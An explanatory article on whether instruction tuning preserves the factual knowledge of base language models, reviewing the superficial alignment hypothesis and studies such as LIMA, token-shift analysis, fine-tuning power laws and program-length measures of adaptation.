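# Knowledge accessible from base language models and from their instruction-tuned versions

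## What are base and instruction-tuned models, and when does a model count as knowing a fact?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. A base model is a language model that has had only its first and by far largest round of training, on trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code. It continues whatever text it receives. An instruction-tuned model starts with the base model's weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and is trained further, in stages collectively called post-training, to answer requests in conversation. ChatGPT and its competitors run on instruction-tuned models.

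Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, so most of the facts that an instruction-tuned model can state must come from its base model. But the tuned model may be unable to state some facts that the base model can. Some researchers hold that post-training teaches little besides the form of the answers, a view called the superficial alignment hypothesis, while others have measured losses in factual recall. How many of the facts that a base model can state can it still state after instruction tuning? And if it can state fewer, what does that imply for training models to be honest?

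### How a base model becomes an instruction-tuned one

Pretraining, the first round, trains the model only to predict the next token. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) illustrates this with the sentence about the quick brown fox. The model receives the first four words, and training raises the probability it gives to "jumps". It then receives five words, and training raises the probability of "over", and so on to the end of the text. Training lowers the loss, which is the sum over all positions of −log p(token | all tokens before it). With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a model that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of about 10.4 per token, and a model that gives the right token a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. Facts enter the weights because they lower this loss, as when the model gives "Berlin"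 a high probability after "The capital of Germany is". Falsehoods enter in the same way, since the loss depends only on which token the document contains.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining but different text. Developers collect requests, pair each with a good answer, and train the model to predict the answer from the request. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) gives the objective as the average of −log p(response | instruction) over all the pairs, so the model is not trained to predict the request. Developers usually mark the start of the user's turn and the model's turn with special tokens, which they add to the vocabulary and put in every example in a fixed layout called the chat template. After enough examples, the model answers whenever these tokens appear, even if the user didn't ask a question. In Patel's example, the user types only "alligator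 and crocodile", and a chat model describes and compares the two animals.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into a series called InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstration answers from hired labelers. The labelers then ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, and the team used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a labeler would prefer. Finally, the fine-tuned model answered some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and the team adjusted the fine-tuned model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Labelers preferred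 the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The smaller model presumably stores fewer facts, so the preference must have rested largely on other qualities, such as whether the answer did what the prompt asked.

Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks uses a check for correctness instead of a predicted preference. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a program, software tests the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) separates the generator, which produces the attempts, from the trainer, which updates the weights, and finds that the generator uses most of the time and energy. Models trained heavily this way often write long intermediate steps, called thinking, before they answer. The training is meant to produce correct final results, and any effect on the recall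 of facts is incidental.

These stages are less distinct in recent models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, released with the data and checkpoint from every stage. Pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by a "midtraining" stage of another 100 billion, to which the team added instructions and thinking traces. The Olmo 3 base model has therefore already been trained on many requests followed by answers. The team then made a Think version and an Instruct version from it, each through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Comparing a base model with its finished chat version measures the combined effect of all the stages between them, so finding the stage at which a fact went missing requires intermediate checkpoints.

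### One fact, three prompts

Khalil and Mourad's *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) describes their entry in a competition to extract facts from open models without using any outside source. One of their example questions is about the area of Vygozero, a lake in north-western Russia. A tester can ask a model this question in three ways.

| Prompt | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Chat request | "How large is Vygozero?", between a marker that opens the user's turn and a marker that opens the model's turn |
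| Completion prompt | "The area of Vygozero is" |
| Few-shot completion prompt | "Lake Victoria has an area of 68,800 square kilometres. Lake Constance has an area of 536 square kilometres. Vygozero has an area of" |

The plain completion prompt allows many kinds of answer. A travel guide, for example, might continue it with "smaller than that of Lake Onega", which is true but gives no figure. The solved examples in the few-shot prompt set the form of the answer (a number, then a unit) without changing the weights. They can also bias the answer, because a model that has just read about two enormous lakes may be more likely to give a large number. Khalil and Mourad therefore took one example from each fifth of the range of known areas. They also cut every output at the first line break, since a base model may well continue with the next lake.

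A base model given a bare question, with no markers or examples, may well respond with more questions. Patel explains that the training data contain lists of questions, such as exam papers, in which the most likely text after one question is the next question. Other typical outputs, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, are repeating the question, writing both sides of a conversation, and imitating the style of a web page. All of these are reasonable continuations, and none is evidence that the model lacks the fact. If the tester writes "Question:" before the text and "Answer:" after it, the prompt resembles a common document pattern, and a base model will often supply the answer.

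Part of the advantage of tuned models is therefore that they are easier to prompt. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but in only 71% when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. But Raschka warns that an instruction-tuned model can do much worse when a tester leaves out its chat template, so a low score on a completion prompt may reflect an unfamiliar format. Khalil and Mourad tested their tuned models with and without the template.

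### Encoded, sampled and usual answers

A model outputs probabilities for the next token, and software samples the answer one token at a time, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Suppose someone asks a base model ten times for the capital of Australia and gets Sydney five times, Canberra three times and Melbourne twice. The most frequent answer is Sydney, so the model scores 0 out of 1 if it is judged by its most frequent answer. The sampling ceiling is the share of questions for which at least one sample is correct, and no method of choosing among the samples can score higher. Here the ceiling is 1 out of 1 because Canberra is among the samples.

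Suppose the tuned version answers Sydney nine times and Melbourne once. The score for the most frequent answer is still 0, but the ceiling has dropped from 1 to 0. A tester who collected only one answer per question could easily miss this change.

Khalil and Mourad computed both scores on 100 questions about areas, with 8 to 12 samples for each wording. For Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters, the ceiling fell from 0.95 in the base version to 0.69 in the tuned one. For the older Gemma 2 of the same size, it fell only from 0.82 to 0.77, a gap that could be chance with so few questions. They took the large drop to mean that some answers no longer appeared in the model's outputs at all, and the small one to mean that the model still produced the right answers but was worse at choosing them.

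A ceiling is hard to interpret without the number of samples used to measure it. If a model gives the right answer with probability p on each draw, the chance of seeing it at least once in n draws is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.03, that is 26% with ten samples and 86% with 64. Lucky guesses also raise the ceiling. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three instruction-tuned models. The most frequent answer was right for 22% of the questions, and at least one sampled answer was right for 44%. The paper used kinds of fact that are hard to guess, such as a person's spouse or a book's author, but acknowledges that guessing may account for part of the difference.

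A model can also hold a fact in its weights but fail to produce it, so researchers need an indirect test to show that the fact is there. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) recreate the setting in which the model probably learned the fact. They give it a Wikipedia passage that breaks off just before the answer, or the same passage followed by a question, and draw eight responses. If more than half of the gradable responses are correct in either setting, they count the fact as encoded. To count as knowing the fact, the model must pass the same threshold without the passage on each of four questions, which cover two wordings and both directions (where did Oasis play their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club). On 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98%. With thinking switched off, the models failed to recall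 between a quarter and a third of all the facts.

A reader might be able to guess the ending from the passage without knowing the fact. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping only endings that a reader could not easily guess, and by switching thinking off for the encoding test. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) use a much smaller hint. They start the model's response with the first token of the correct answer and let the model finish. Across 16 instruction-tuned models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens, whereas a random first token lowered accuracy. But even one token gives away part of the answer, and Sok and colleagues accept that a correction does not by itself prove that the model had encoded the fact.

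Gekhman and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier to estimate, from the model's internal activity, whether a proposed answer to a question is correct. They measure knowledge as the share of pairs, each made of one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer scores higher. When asked who produces the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, most likely because BMW makes an engine with the same code. The correct answers ranked higher in three of eight pairs by those probabilities and in all eight by the classifier's scores. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The classifier had learned from labelled answers to other questions, so the result shows that the information is present inside the network but not that the model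 can use it.

A model can encode a fact and still answer incorrectly, or answer correctly without encoding the fact. A claim that instruction tuning destroyed knowledge could mean that the model's usual answer changed, that the correct answer no longer appears in its samples, or that its weights no longer encode the fact. It is far easier to show that the usual answer changed than to show that the weights lost the fact.

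### Multiple choice and open recall

All the tests so far require the model to produce the answer, but many of the best-known benchmarks only require it to choose one. MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, has four options per question, so a model that knows nothing will get about a quarter of the questions right by guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 70% then corresponds to knowing 60%. If tuning cut that 60% to 50%, the score would fall only to 62.5%, a drop of 7.5 points for a 10-point loss of knowledge. Real models rarely guess blindly. A model that can rule out two options has an even chance on the remaining pair, so its score understates the loss even more.

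Repeating a question helps to some extent to distinguish knowledge from guessing. In their multiple-choice tests, Calderon and colleagues asked each question eight times and moved the correct answer so that it appeared in each position twice. A model that guessed at random each time would get more than half of the eight right in under 3% of cases. But a model may choose the same option all eight times merely because it sounds right, and if that option is also the true one, the model will appear to know the answer.

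Choosing an answer also draws on a different ability from producing one, and a model can evidently recognise an answer it would not have produced. Calderon and colleagues found that most models did worse on reverse questions when they had to produce the answer. GPT-5, for example, recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the direct form and 74% in the reverse. When the models chose from four options instead, the disadvantage disappeared, and nine of the 13 did better on the reverse questions.

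People often cite OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) as evidence that tuning is harmless. It reports that the base version of GPT-4 and the version after RLHF did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions of the exams tested, and OpenAI concluded that the exam abilities came mainly from pretraining. That conclusion seems fair for recognition, but an unchanged average could hide a loss of open recall, because a model that no longer produces an answer unaided may still pick it out from a list of four.

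## What is the superficial alignment hypothesis, and what evidence was it built on?

OpenAI's conclusion about GPT-4 covered only its exam abilities. Two months later, in May 2023, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, a far broader claim about everything a language model knows and can do. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, the paper's word for post-training, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

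A base model can continue exam papers, forum arguments, recipes and advertisements, each in its own format. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, tuning trains the model to always use one format, the helpful reply to a request, to express what it had already learned.

Read strictly, the first half of the hypothesis only concerns where knowledge comes from. It would still be true if tuning taught the model nothing new but left it unable to state a tenth of the facts it learned in pretraining. But Zhou and colleagues also wrote that tuning serves to "expose" what the model had learned, which at least suggests that little of that knowledge is lost in tuning.

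They tested the hypothesis only indirectly, through its corollary that if tuning mostly teaches a format, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

### One thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues created LIMA by fine-tuning LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on 1,000 requests paired with answers, without reinforcement learning. They took 400 of the pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. They wrote another 200 themselves and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wanted widely varied requests with answers in a single style. From Stack Exchange, for example, they kept only highly rated answers and excluded any that were written in the first person or referred to other answers.

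The researchers then gave LIMA and five other chat models 300 new prompts and showed crowd workers two answers at a time. The workers marked one answer as significantly better or said that neither was.

| LIMA compared with | LIMA better | Neither | LIMA worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI, with RLHF) | 44% | 21% | 35% |
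| Alpaca 65B (LLaMA tuned on 52,000 examples) | 53% | 21% | 26% |

The paper's headline figure, that LIMA's answers were equivalent to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, comes from adding the first two columns. One critic objected to this in a forum post, *MetaAI*, and estimated how the workers would have answered if they had been forced to choose. If the strength of their preferences follows a bell curve, LIMA would win 29% of the time against GPT-4 and 54% against DaVinci003. The 29% is still a respectable result for a model tuned on 1,000 examples, since GPT-4 was the best commercial model of the day.

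The experiment supports the corollary fairly well. The comparison with Alpaca is the cleanest because both models started from LLaMA, and LIMA, trained on 1,000 curated examples, outperformed Alpaca, trained on 52,000. Further tests with smaller LLaMA models also support the corollary. Using up to sixteen times as many examples did not raise the helpfulness scores that ChatGPT gave the answers, but filtering the examples for quality raised them by half a point on a six-point scale. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations to LIMA's training set, its failures in live dialogue fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty conversations can hardly have taught the model much about the world, so it must already have had most of what it needed to hold a conversation.

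The other four comparisons are much harder to interpret because those models came from different base models. GPT-4 may have won because of better pretraining, more post-training or both.

### Preference and knowledge

Zhou and colleagues asked workers to imagine they had asked the question themselves and to choose the answer that best satisfied their needs. A worker who doesn't check the facts may well prefer a fluent false answer to a clumsy true one. The paper reported no factual benchmark for LIMA and did not test whether it could state the same facts as LLaMA.

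One of the paper's sample conversations contains such an error. LIMA plays a time traveller who goes to see the Apollo 11 landing, and it twice mentions Neil Armstrong's first step. Asked to describe the scene more fully, it writes well and gives the correct date for the landing and the correct time for the first step, but it has Buzz Aldrin step out first and Armstrong follow a few moments later. Nobody put the same question to LLaMA, so the example can't show whether tuning contributed to the mistake.

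The critic in *MetaAI* also complained about the missing benchmarks. One commenter replied that tests like MMLU measure capabilities, which alignment training is very unlikely to improve. Another argued that human judgments are generally more informative than benchmarks, whose questions may have leaked into the training data. Both replies are reasonable if the aim is to judge whether LIMA is a good assistant. But checking whether tuning preserves knowledge means looking for a drop in the score, and a test like MMLU would suit that well even if tuning is unlikely to raise the score.

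### The token-shift analysis

LIMA was indirect evidence, since it showed how little tuning data a good assistant needs but not what tuning changes. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and tuned models token by token. Their method has four steps:

1. The tuned model receives a request and writes a complete answer, always taking its most probable next token.
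2. At each position in that answer, the base model receives the same request followed by everything the tuned model had written up to that point.
3. The base model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the researchers look up the rank of the token that the tuned model chose.
4. If the rank is 1, they call the position unshifted. Ranks 2 and 3 are marginal, and anything lower is shifted.

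In one example, the user asks who created Superman. The tuned model, Llama 2 Chat, thanks the user for asking, names Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, and calls them "two American comic book artists and writers". After "comic book", it gives "artists" a probability of 48% and "writers" 45%. Given the same words, the base model gives "writers" 58% and "artists" 13%. Because "artists" ranks third in the base model, the position is classed as marginal.

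Across 1,000 requests, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and 92.2% were either unshifted or marginal. Lin and colleagues compared three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, and about 5% to 8% of positions were shifted in each pair. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic. Some opened a reply ("Thank", "Hello", "Here"), some introduced a caveat or refusal ("However", "sorry", "cannot"), and "Remember" typically began the closing advice. Content words, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about a dog, were mostly unshifted. The two models' predictions also became more similar as the answer went on. After about five tokens, the tuned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five, and near the end the base model often gave it a probability close to 1.

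Lin and colleagues concluded that the knowledge in tuned models' answers comes mostly from the base model, and that tuning mainly teaches the language style of an assistant. As further support, they got base models to behave like assistants by using a fixed prompt with three examples, a method they called URIAL.

### Whose context is it?

In this analysis, the base model only predicts each next token of a text that the tuned model has already written, so at later positions it has more of that text to help it. When it predicts "Shuster", the context already contains Superman, Jerry Siegel and "Joe". Its agreement with the tuned model on that token is weak evidence that it would have named the two men on its own.

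The probability that the base model would write the whole answer alone is the product of its probabilities at every position:

P(answer | request) = p(o₁ | request) × p(o₂ | request, o₁) × … × p(oₙ | request, o₁, …, oₙ₋₁)

where o₁ to oₙ are the tokens of the tuned model's answer. A single very unlikely token makes the whole product small, however well the models agree elsewhere. Even if the base model always took its top choice, it would reproduce the answer only if every position were unshifted. If each position had an independent 77.7% chance of that, the chance of getting through just ten tokens would be 8%. Real positions aren't independent, and the shifts are concentrated at the start of the answer, where they do the most damage. A base model that opens with another question instead of "Thank you for asking!" may never reach the part about Superman.

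This objection has limits, because a base model doesn't have to use the tuned model's words to state the same fact. The text up to "The Superman cartoon character was created by" is effectively a completion prompt, and a base model that ranks "Jerry" first after it can state the fact. Lin and colleagues claimed roughly that a suitable prefix can bring out what the base model knows. But they measured an average over all tokens, and only a few tokens in an answer are the first word of a fact.

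The average can also hide a changed fact. In one case study, Lin and colleagues asked whether the Facebook corporation had changed its name. The base model Mistral 7B, with the URIAL prompt, answered that it had become Meta Platforms in October 2021. Its instruction-tuned version answered that it had not, and that the company was still called Facebook, Inc. Lin and colleagues took this as a sign that supervised fine-tuning can make a model forget. If one ran the token-shift analysis on the tuned model's answer, the word "No" might count as shifted. But the base model would probably agree with most of what follows "No, Facebook corporation did not", because it is the natural way to finish the sentence. Nearly all the positions would then be unshifted, even though the answer is wrong.

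A more basic gap is that the analysis covers only tokens that the tuned model wrote. It can show that the base model would have given those tokens high probability, but it can't detect facts that the base model would have included in its output and the tuned model omitted. Those facts are the relevant ones for determining what tuning loses.

### Can a prompted base model reproduce the answers?

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, let base models write their own answers and looked for differences in both directions between these and the tuned models' answers. They used 434 short questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions from the LIMA data, and tested the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral alongside their tuned counterparts.

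To see what tuning removes, Lake and colleagues drew five answers per question from the base Llama 2 and compared them with an answer from the chat version. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how much of its content the chat answer covered. Base answers with content that the chat model had left out tended to be unhelpful. On the controversial questions, the chat model's answers were also about eleven times as long (412 words on average against 37) and far more often presented both sides. Lake and colleagues concluded that the tuned model loses little useful information and combines into one answer what the base model spreads over several. Of the three pieces of evidence, only this one bears on whether tuning loses information. But the ratings measured helpfulness rather than accuracy, and questions with several acceptable answers are poorly suited to finding missing facts.

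They then tested whether the base model could reproduce the tuned model's answers, measuring similarity by word overlap. They reduced each answer to its set of distinct word stems, left out common function words, and divided the number of stems that two answers share by the number that appear in either. The tuned model's own answers to the same question differ, so the target was their average similarity to each other, which was 0.36 for Llama 2 on the controversial questions.

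| What the base model received | Closest of five answers | Average of five answers |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone, in a simple template | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Three examples with human-written answers | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Three examples with the tuned model's answers | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| The three most similar questions, with the tuned model's answers | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Three examples, plus a summary of the tuned model's answer to this question | 0.31 | 0.25 |

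On the open-ended questions, the best prompt reached 0.33 against a target of 0.34. Lake and colleagues concluded from these results that tuned behaviour can be recovered from the base model without changing its weights.

The result is weaker than it looks, partly because it compares the best of five base answers with the tuned model's average. If both figures are averages, the gap on the controversial questions is 0.25 to 0.36. Lake and colleagues chose the best of five because they expected a base model's answers to vary more and wanted to know whether some come close to the tuned model's. This is a fair test of what the base model can produce, but not of what it usually produces.

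The summary is a bigger problem because GPT-4 wrote it from the answer that the base model was supposed to reproduce, so the prompt may supply facts as well as format. Without the summary, the base model scored no higher than 0.27. Much of the improvement over prompting with the question alone came from adding three examples about other topics, which fits the idea that tuning teaches format. Adding the summary raised the score from 0.27 to 0.31, but this gain can't show that the base model already had the content, because the summary included information about it.

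Word overlap also changes very little when an answer gets a single fact wrong. If two answers each have 100 distinct stems and share 51 of them, their similarity is 51/149, or 0.342. If one of the shared stems is a name and the base model gets it wrong, the similarity falls to 50/150, or 0.333. Replacing a shared adjective with a different one would lower it by the same amount.

Lake and colleagues acknowledged that the measure is imperfect and that larger models might behave differently. Lin and colleagues expected some tasks, including coding and mathematics, to still require tuning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) later accepted that much of the difference between base and chat models lies in a small set of stylistic tokens, but argued from its own results that reasoning abilities may not be so superficial.

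## Does fine-tuning teach more than format, and can the hypothesis be tested?

The evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis came mostly from open-ended requests, where many answers are acceptable. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) asked whether the hypothesis also holds for tasks with checkable answers. They took its corollary to mean that a model should need only a small number of examples to reach its best performance on a task.

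They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, each on up to 10,000 examples of a single task. The tasks were coding, following instructions with checkable constraints, school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and multihop questions, which require the model to chain facts together. For example, to name the government position held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*, the model must recall that Shirley Temple played the part, and then that she served as Chief of Protocol.

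### Accuracy and the number of examples

If a few examples were enough, accuracy would rise quickly and then stay flat. Raghavendra and colleagues instead found that it followed a power law:

P = a × D^(1/b)

Here P is the accuracy in percent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. For the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The fitted accuracy is about 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500, the whole training set. Every tenfold increase in data multiplies accuracy by 1.35. The formula describes only the tested range, since it would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples, but accuracy shows no sign of a plateau within that range.

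Coding fits the hypothesis much better. For the same model, b is 23.43, and the fitted accuracy rises only from 33% after 100 examples to 40% after 10,000.

The researchers then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers to mathematics and multihop questions by type of error. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew.

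They also fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 on the 1,000 examples in the LIMA training set and another on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged which answers were better, using the instructions from the LIMA paper, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy 0.24% of the time. The kind of evaluation used for LIMA therefore favored the copy that solved fewer problems.

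These results are strong evidence against the claim that a few examples are enough, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning taught the models new mathematics. A base model may have most of the required skill but use it unreliably, and Raghavendra and colleagues accept that their models may have learned to apply their reasoning more effectively.

Their last experiment tested whether fine-tuning can add facts. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, the cutoff of the Llama 3 model's pretraining data, and wrote a direct question and a multihop question about each. After fine-tuning on the events, the base model answered 65 direct and 37 multihop questions correctly. A copy first tuned on multihop reasoning answered 81 and 55. The direct questions were in the training data, so those scores largely reflect memorisation, but the multihop questions were not. Fine-tuning can therefore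 add facts, which isn't surprising, since it adjusts the same weights with the same loss as pretraining. The original hypothesis is only that knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining, so adding facts about 100 events doesn't contradict it.

Before the models had seen the events, the base model answered 8 direct questions correctly and the reasoning-tuned copy answered 32, although the reasoning data contained nothing about the events. The extra answers must have been lucky guesses or facts already in the weights that the base model failed to state. If some were facts already in the weights, tuning made them more accessible.

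### Changing only the output layer

Another way to test the hypothesis is to restrict which part of the model training can change. At each position, a language model turns the text so far into a list of several thousand numbers, h. The output layer then multiplies h by a matrix, W, to give every token in the vocabulary a score. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, froze everything in a base model except W. They trained an adjustment to W to bring the base model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to the chat version's. An adjustment like this can make "To" more likely than "##" at the start of an answer, but it can't change how the network computes h. Chen and colleagues used "superficial knowledge" to mean whatever the adjustment could reproduce.

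| Llama 2 model and test | Base | Base with adjusted output layer | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, harmful answers to harmful requests | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| 13B, harmful answers to harmful requests | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B, GSM8K problems solved | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| 13B, GSM8K problems solved | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| 7B, TruthfulQA answers true and informative | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| 13B, TruthfulQA answers true and informative | 23% | 55% | 71% |

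The adjusted output layer reproduced all of the safety gains and removed toxic answers completely. On GSM8K, it reproduced just over half of the gain for the smaller model, 62% for the larger one, and only a quarter for Mistral. The test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer falsely. The 7B models' scores therefore differ by two questions, which could easily be chance, and the 13B models' scores differ by 16, which is less likely to be chance.

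One GSM8K problem asks for the total cost of three orders from a bakery. The base model adds up three prices and ignores the quantities. With the adjusted output layer, it begins with "To find the total cost" and correctly works out the three subtotals as $204, $160 and $330, but incorrectly adds them up to $894. The chat model gives the same subtotals and the correct sum, $694. The change of style made the model go through the steps, but it didn't fix the addition.

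Chen and colleagues concluded that alignment is largely but not entirely superficial. Their experiment shows that tuning changes more than the last layer, but the rest of the change may not be new knowledge. Tuning could alter the earlier layers in a way that brings out an existing skill. A prompt also changes what those layers compute, without changing any weights. Even the adjustment to the last layer is large. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and the 7B model's h has 4,096 numbers, so W contains about 131 million weights. Whether a change that size counts as superficial depends on how one measures it.

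### Measuring adaptation in bits

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) argues that the dispute has persisted because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Supporters of the hypothesis cite the small number of examples or changed weights, or the success of prompts such as URIAL, and these seem to be different claims. The paper proposes expressing all of them in one unit, the length of a computer program.

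A task T consists of a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs and a function S that scores an output. For GSM8K, the inputs are word problems, and S is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The rest follows from that:

- The score of a program P is its expected result, E[S(x, P(x))], over inputs x drawn from the distribution.
- The task complexity C(T at performance d) is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least d.
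- The conditional complexity C(T at performance d | θ) is the length of the shortest such program when it can read the weights θ of a model for free.
- The information that the model contains about the task is the first complexity minus the second.

A program that solved 90% of school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would have to parse English, plan a solution and calculate. A program with access to a good language model might only need to load the weights, put two solved examples before the problem and print the result. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis states that many tasks of practical interest have high complexity, but low complexity once the program has access to a pretrained model.

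Each way of adapting a model then becomes a program.

| Method | What the program contains | What mostly sets its length |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A script and a few compressed examples, which it places before every question | The compressed prompt and the script |
| Training data | A script and compressed training examples, on which it fine-tunes the model before answering | The compressed examples |
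| Adapter | A script and a small set of additional weights, which it attaches to the model | 16 bits per additional weight, or fewer at lower precision |

The program is a Python script, and its length doesn't include standard libraries or the work of finding the program. The model compresses the examples, so a text to which it gives probability p takes up −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 0.9 takes up about 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 0.001 takes up about 10. Examples that the model could almost have written itself therefore add very little to the program's length, which reflects how much of the program's content is new to the model.

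This accounting also shows a weakness in counting changed weights. Earlier researchers compressed the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version to about one bit per weight, and took this as a sign of how little fine-tuning adds. For a model with 3 billion weights, that is 3 billion bits. The whole GSM8K training set used by Vergara-Browne and colleagues takes up about 30 million bits, so a program that includes the data and repeats the training is about a hundredth as long as the compressed difference.

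They applied all three methods to SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and to the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. They used checkpoints from the end of the first training stage, before midtraining added instructions. With no examples in the prompt, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. The table shows some of the programs' results. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions with checkable constraints, and BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference.

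| Pretrained model and task | Program length | In bytes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, GSM8K | 4,358 bits | 545 bytes | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B, GSM8K | about 1.2 million bits | 150 kilobytes | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, English to French | 3,992 bits | 499 bytes | BLEU of 34.4, up from 22.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B, GSM8K | about 5 million bits | 625 kilobytes | 67.6%, the best found |
| Olmo 3 7B, IFEval | about 25 million bits | 3.1 megabytes | 68.5%, the best found |
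| SmolLM3 3B, GSM8K | about 50 billion bits | 6.25 gigabytes | 58.4%, the best found |

The first row is the best evidence for the hypothesis so far. The program is only 545 bytes, the size of about 90 English words in plain text. The shortest programs were generally prompts, and the script for a prompt takes up 3,704 bits. If this program was a prompt, its compressed examples took up only 654 bits, or 82 bytes. That is too little to teach arithmetic, so the ability to solve most of these problems must already have been in the weights.

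The other rows explain why Raghavendra and colleagues saw steady gains from more data. The program that raised Olmo 3 32B to 78.4% was about 275 times as long as the one that reached 72.2%. SmolLM3's best program was about as large as its 3 billion weights stored at 16 bits each, which suggests that the best method was to replace the entire model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to the power-law objection that their definition includes the level of performance, so a task can need only a short program to reach 70% but a very long one to reach 80%. That seems right, and it shows that the two groups disagree less about the data than about what "saturate" has to mean. They reply to Chen and colleagues that adjusting only the output layer gives programs that are neither short nor accurate, and that there is no reason to limit "superficial" to what a linear layer can express.

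### Can the hypothesis fail this test?

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared pretrained checkpoints with post-trained ones. For the pretrained Olmo 3 7B, the best GSM8K score took a program of about 5 million bits. For the post-trained version, programs longer than 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) improved the score very little. They take this difference as a measure of how post-training surfaces what a model learned in pretraining. In their view, good performance was already accessible, and post-training made the program needed to reach it about 500 times shorter.

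But both models were post-trained on GSM8K and IFEval training data, so they had already received much of the content that the 5-million-bit program would supply. The required program length would fall in the same way whether post-training taught an ability or made an existing ability easier to access. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and ran two further tasks to separate the effects.

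The program lengths are also only upper bounds. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every task, so there may always be a shorter one that nobody has tried. Finding a short program is therefore evidence for the hypothesis, but failing to find one is not evidence against it. The researchers also couldn't measure how complex a task is without a model, so they had to assume that their tasks are complex, though this is very plausible. And they chose not to specify how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for adaptation to count as superficial. Their definition makes the hypothesis much clearer, but the hypothesis can't be refuted until someone chooses those numbers.

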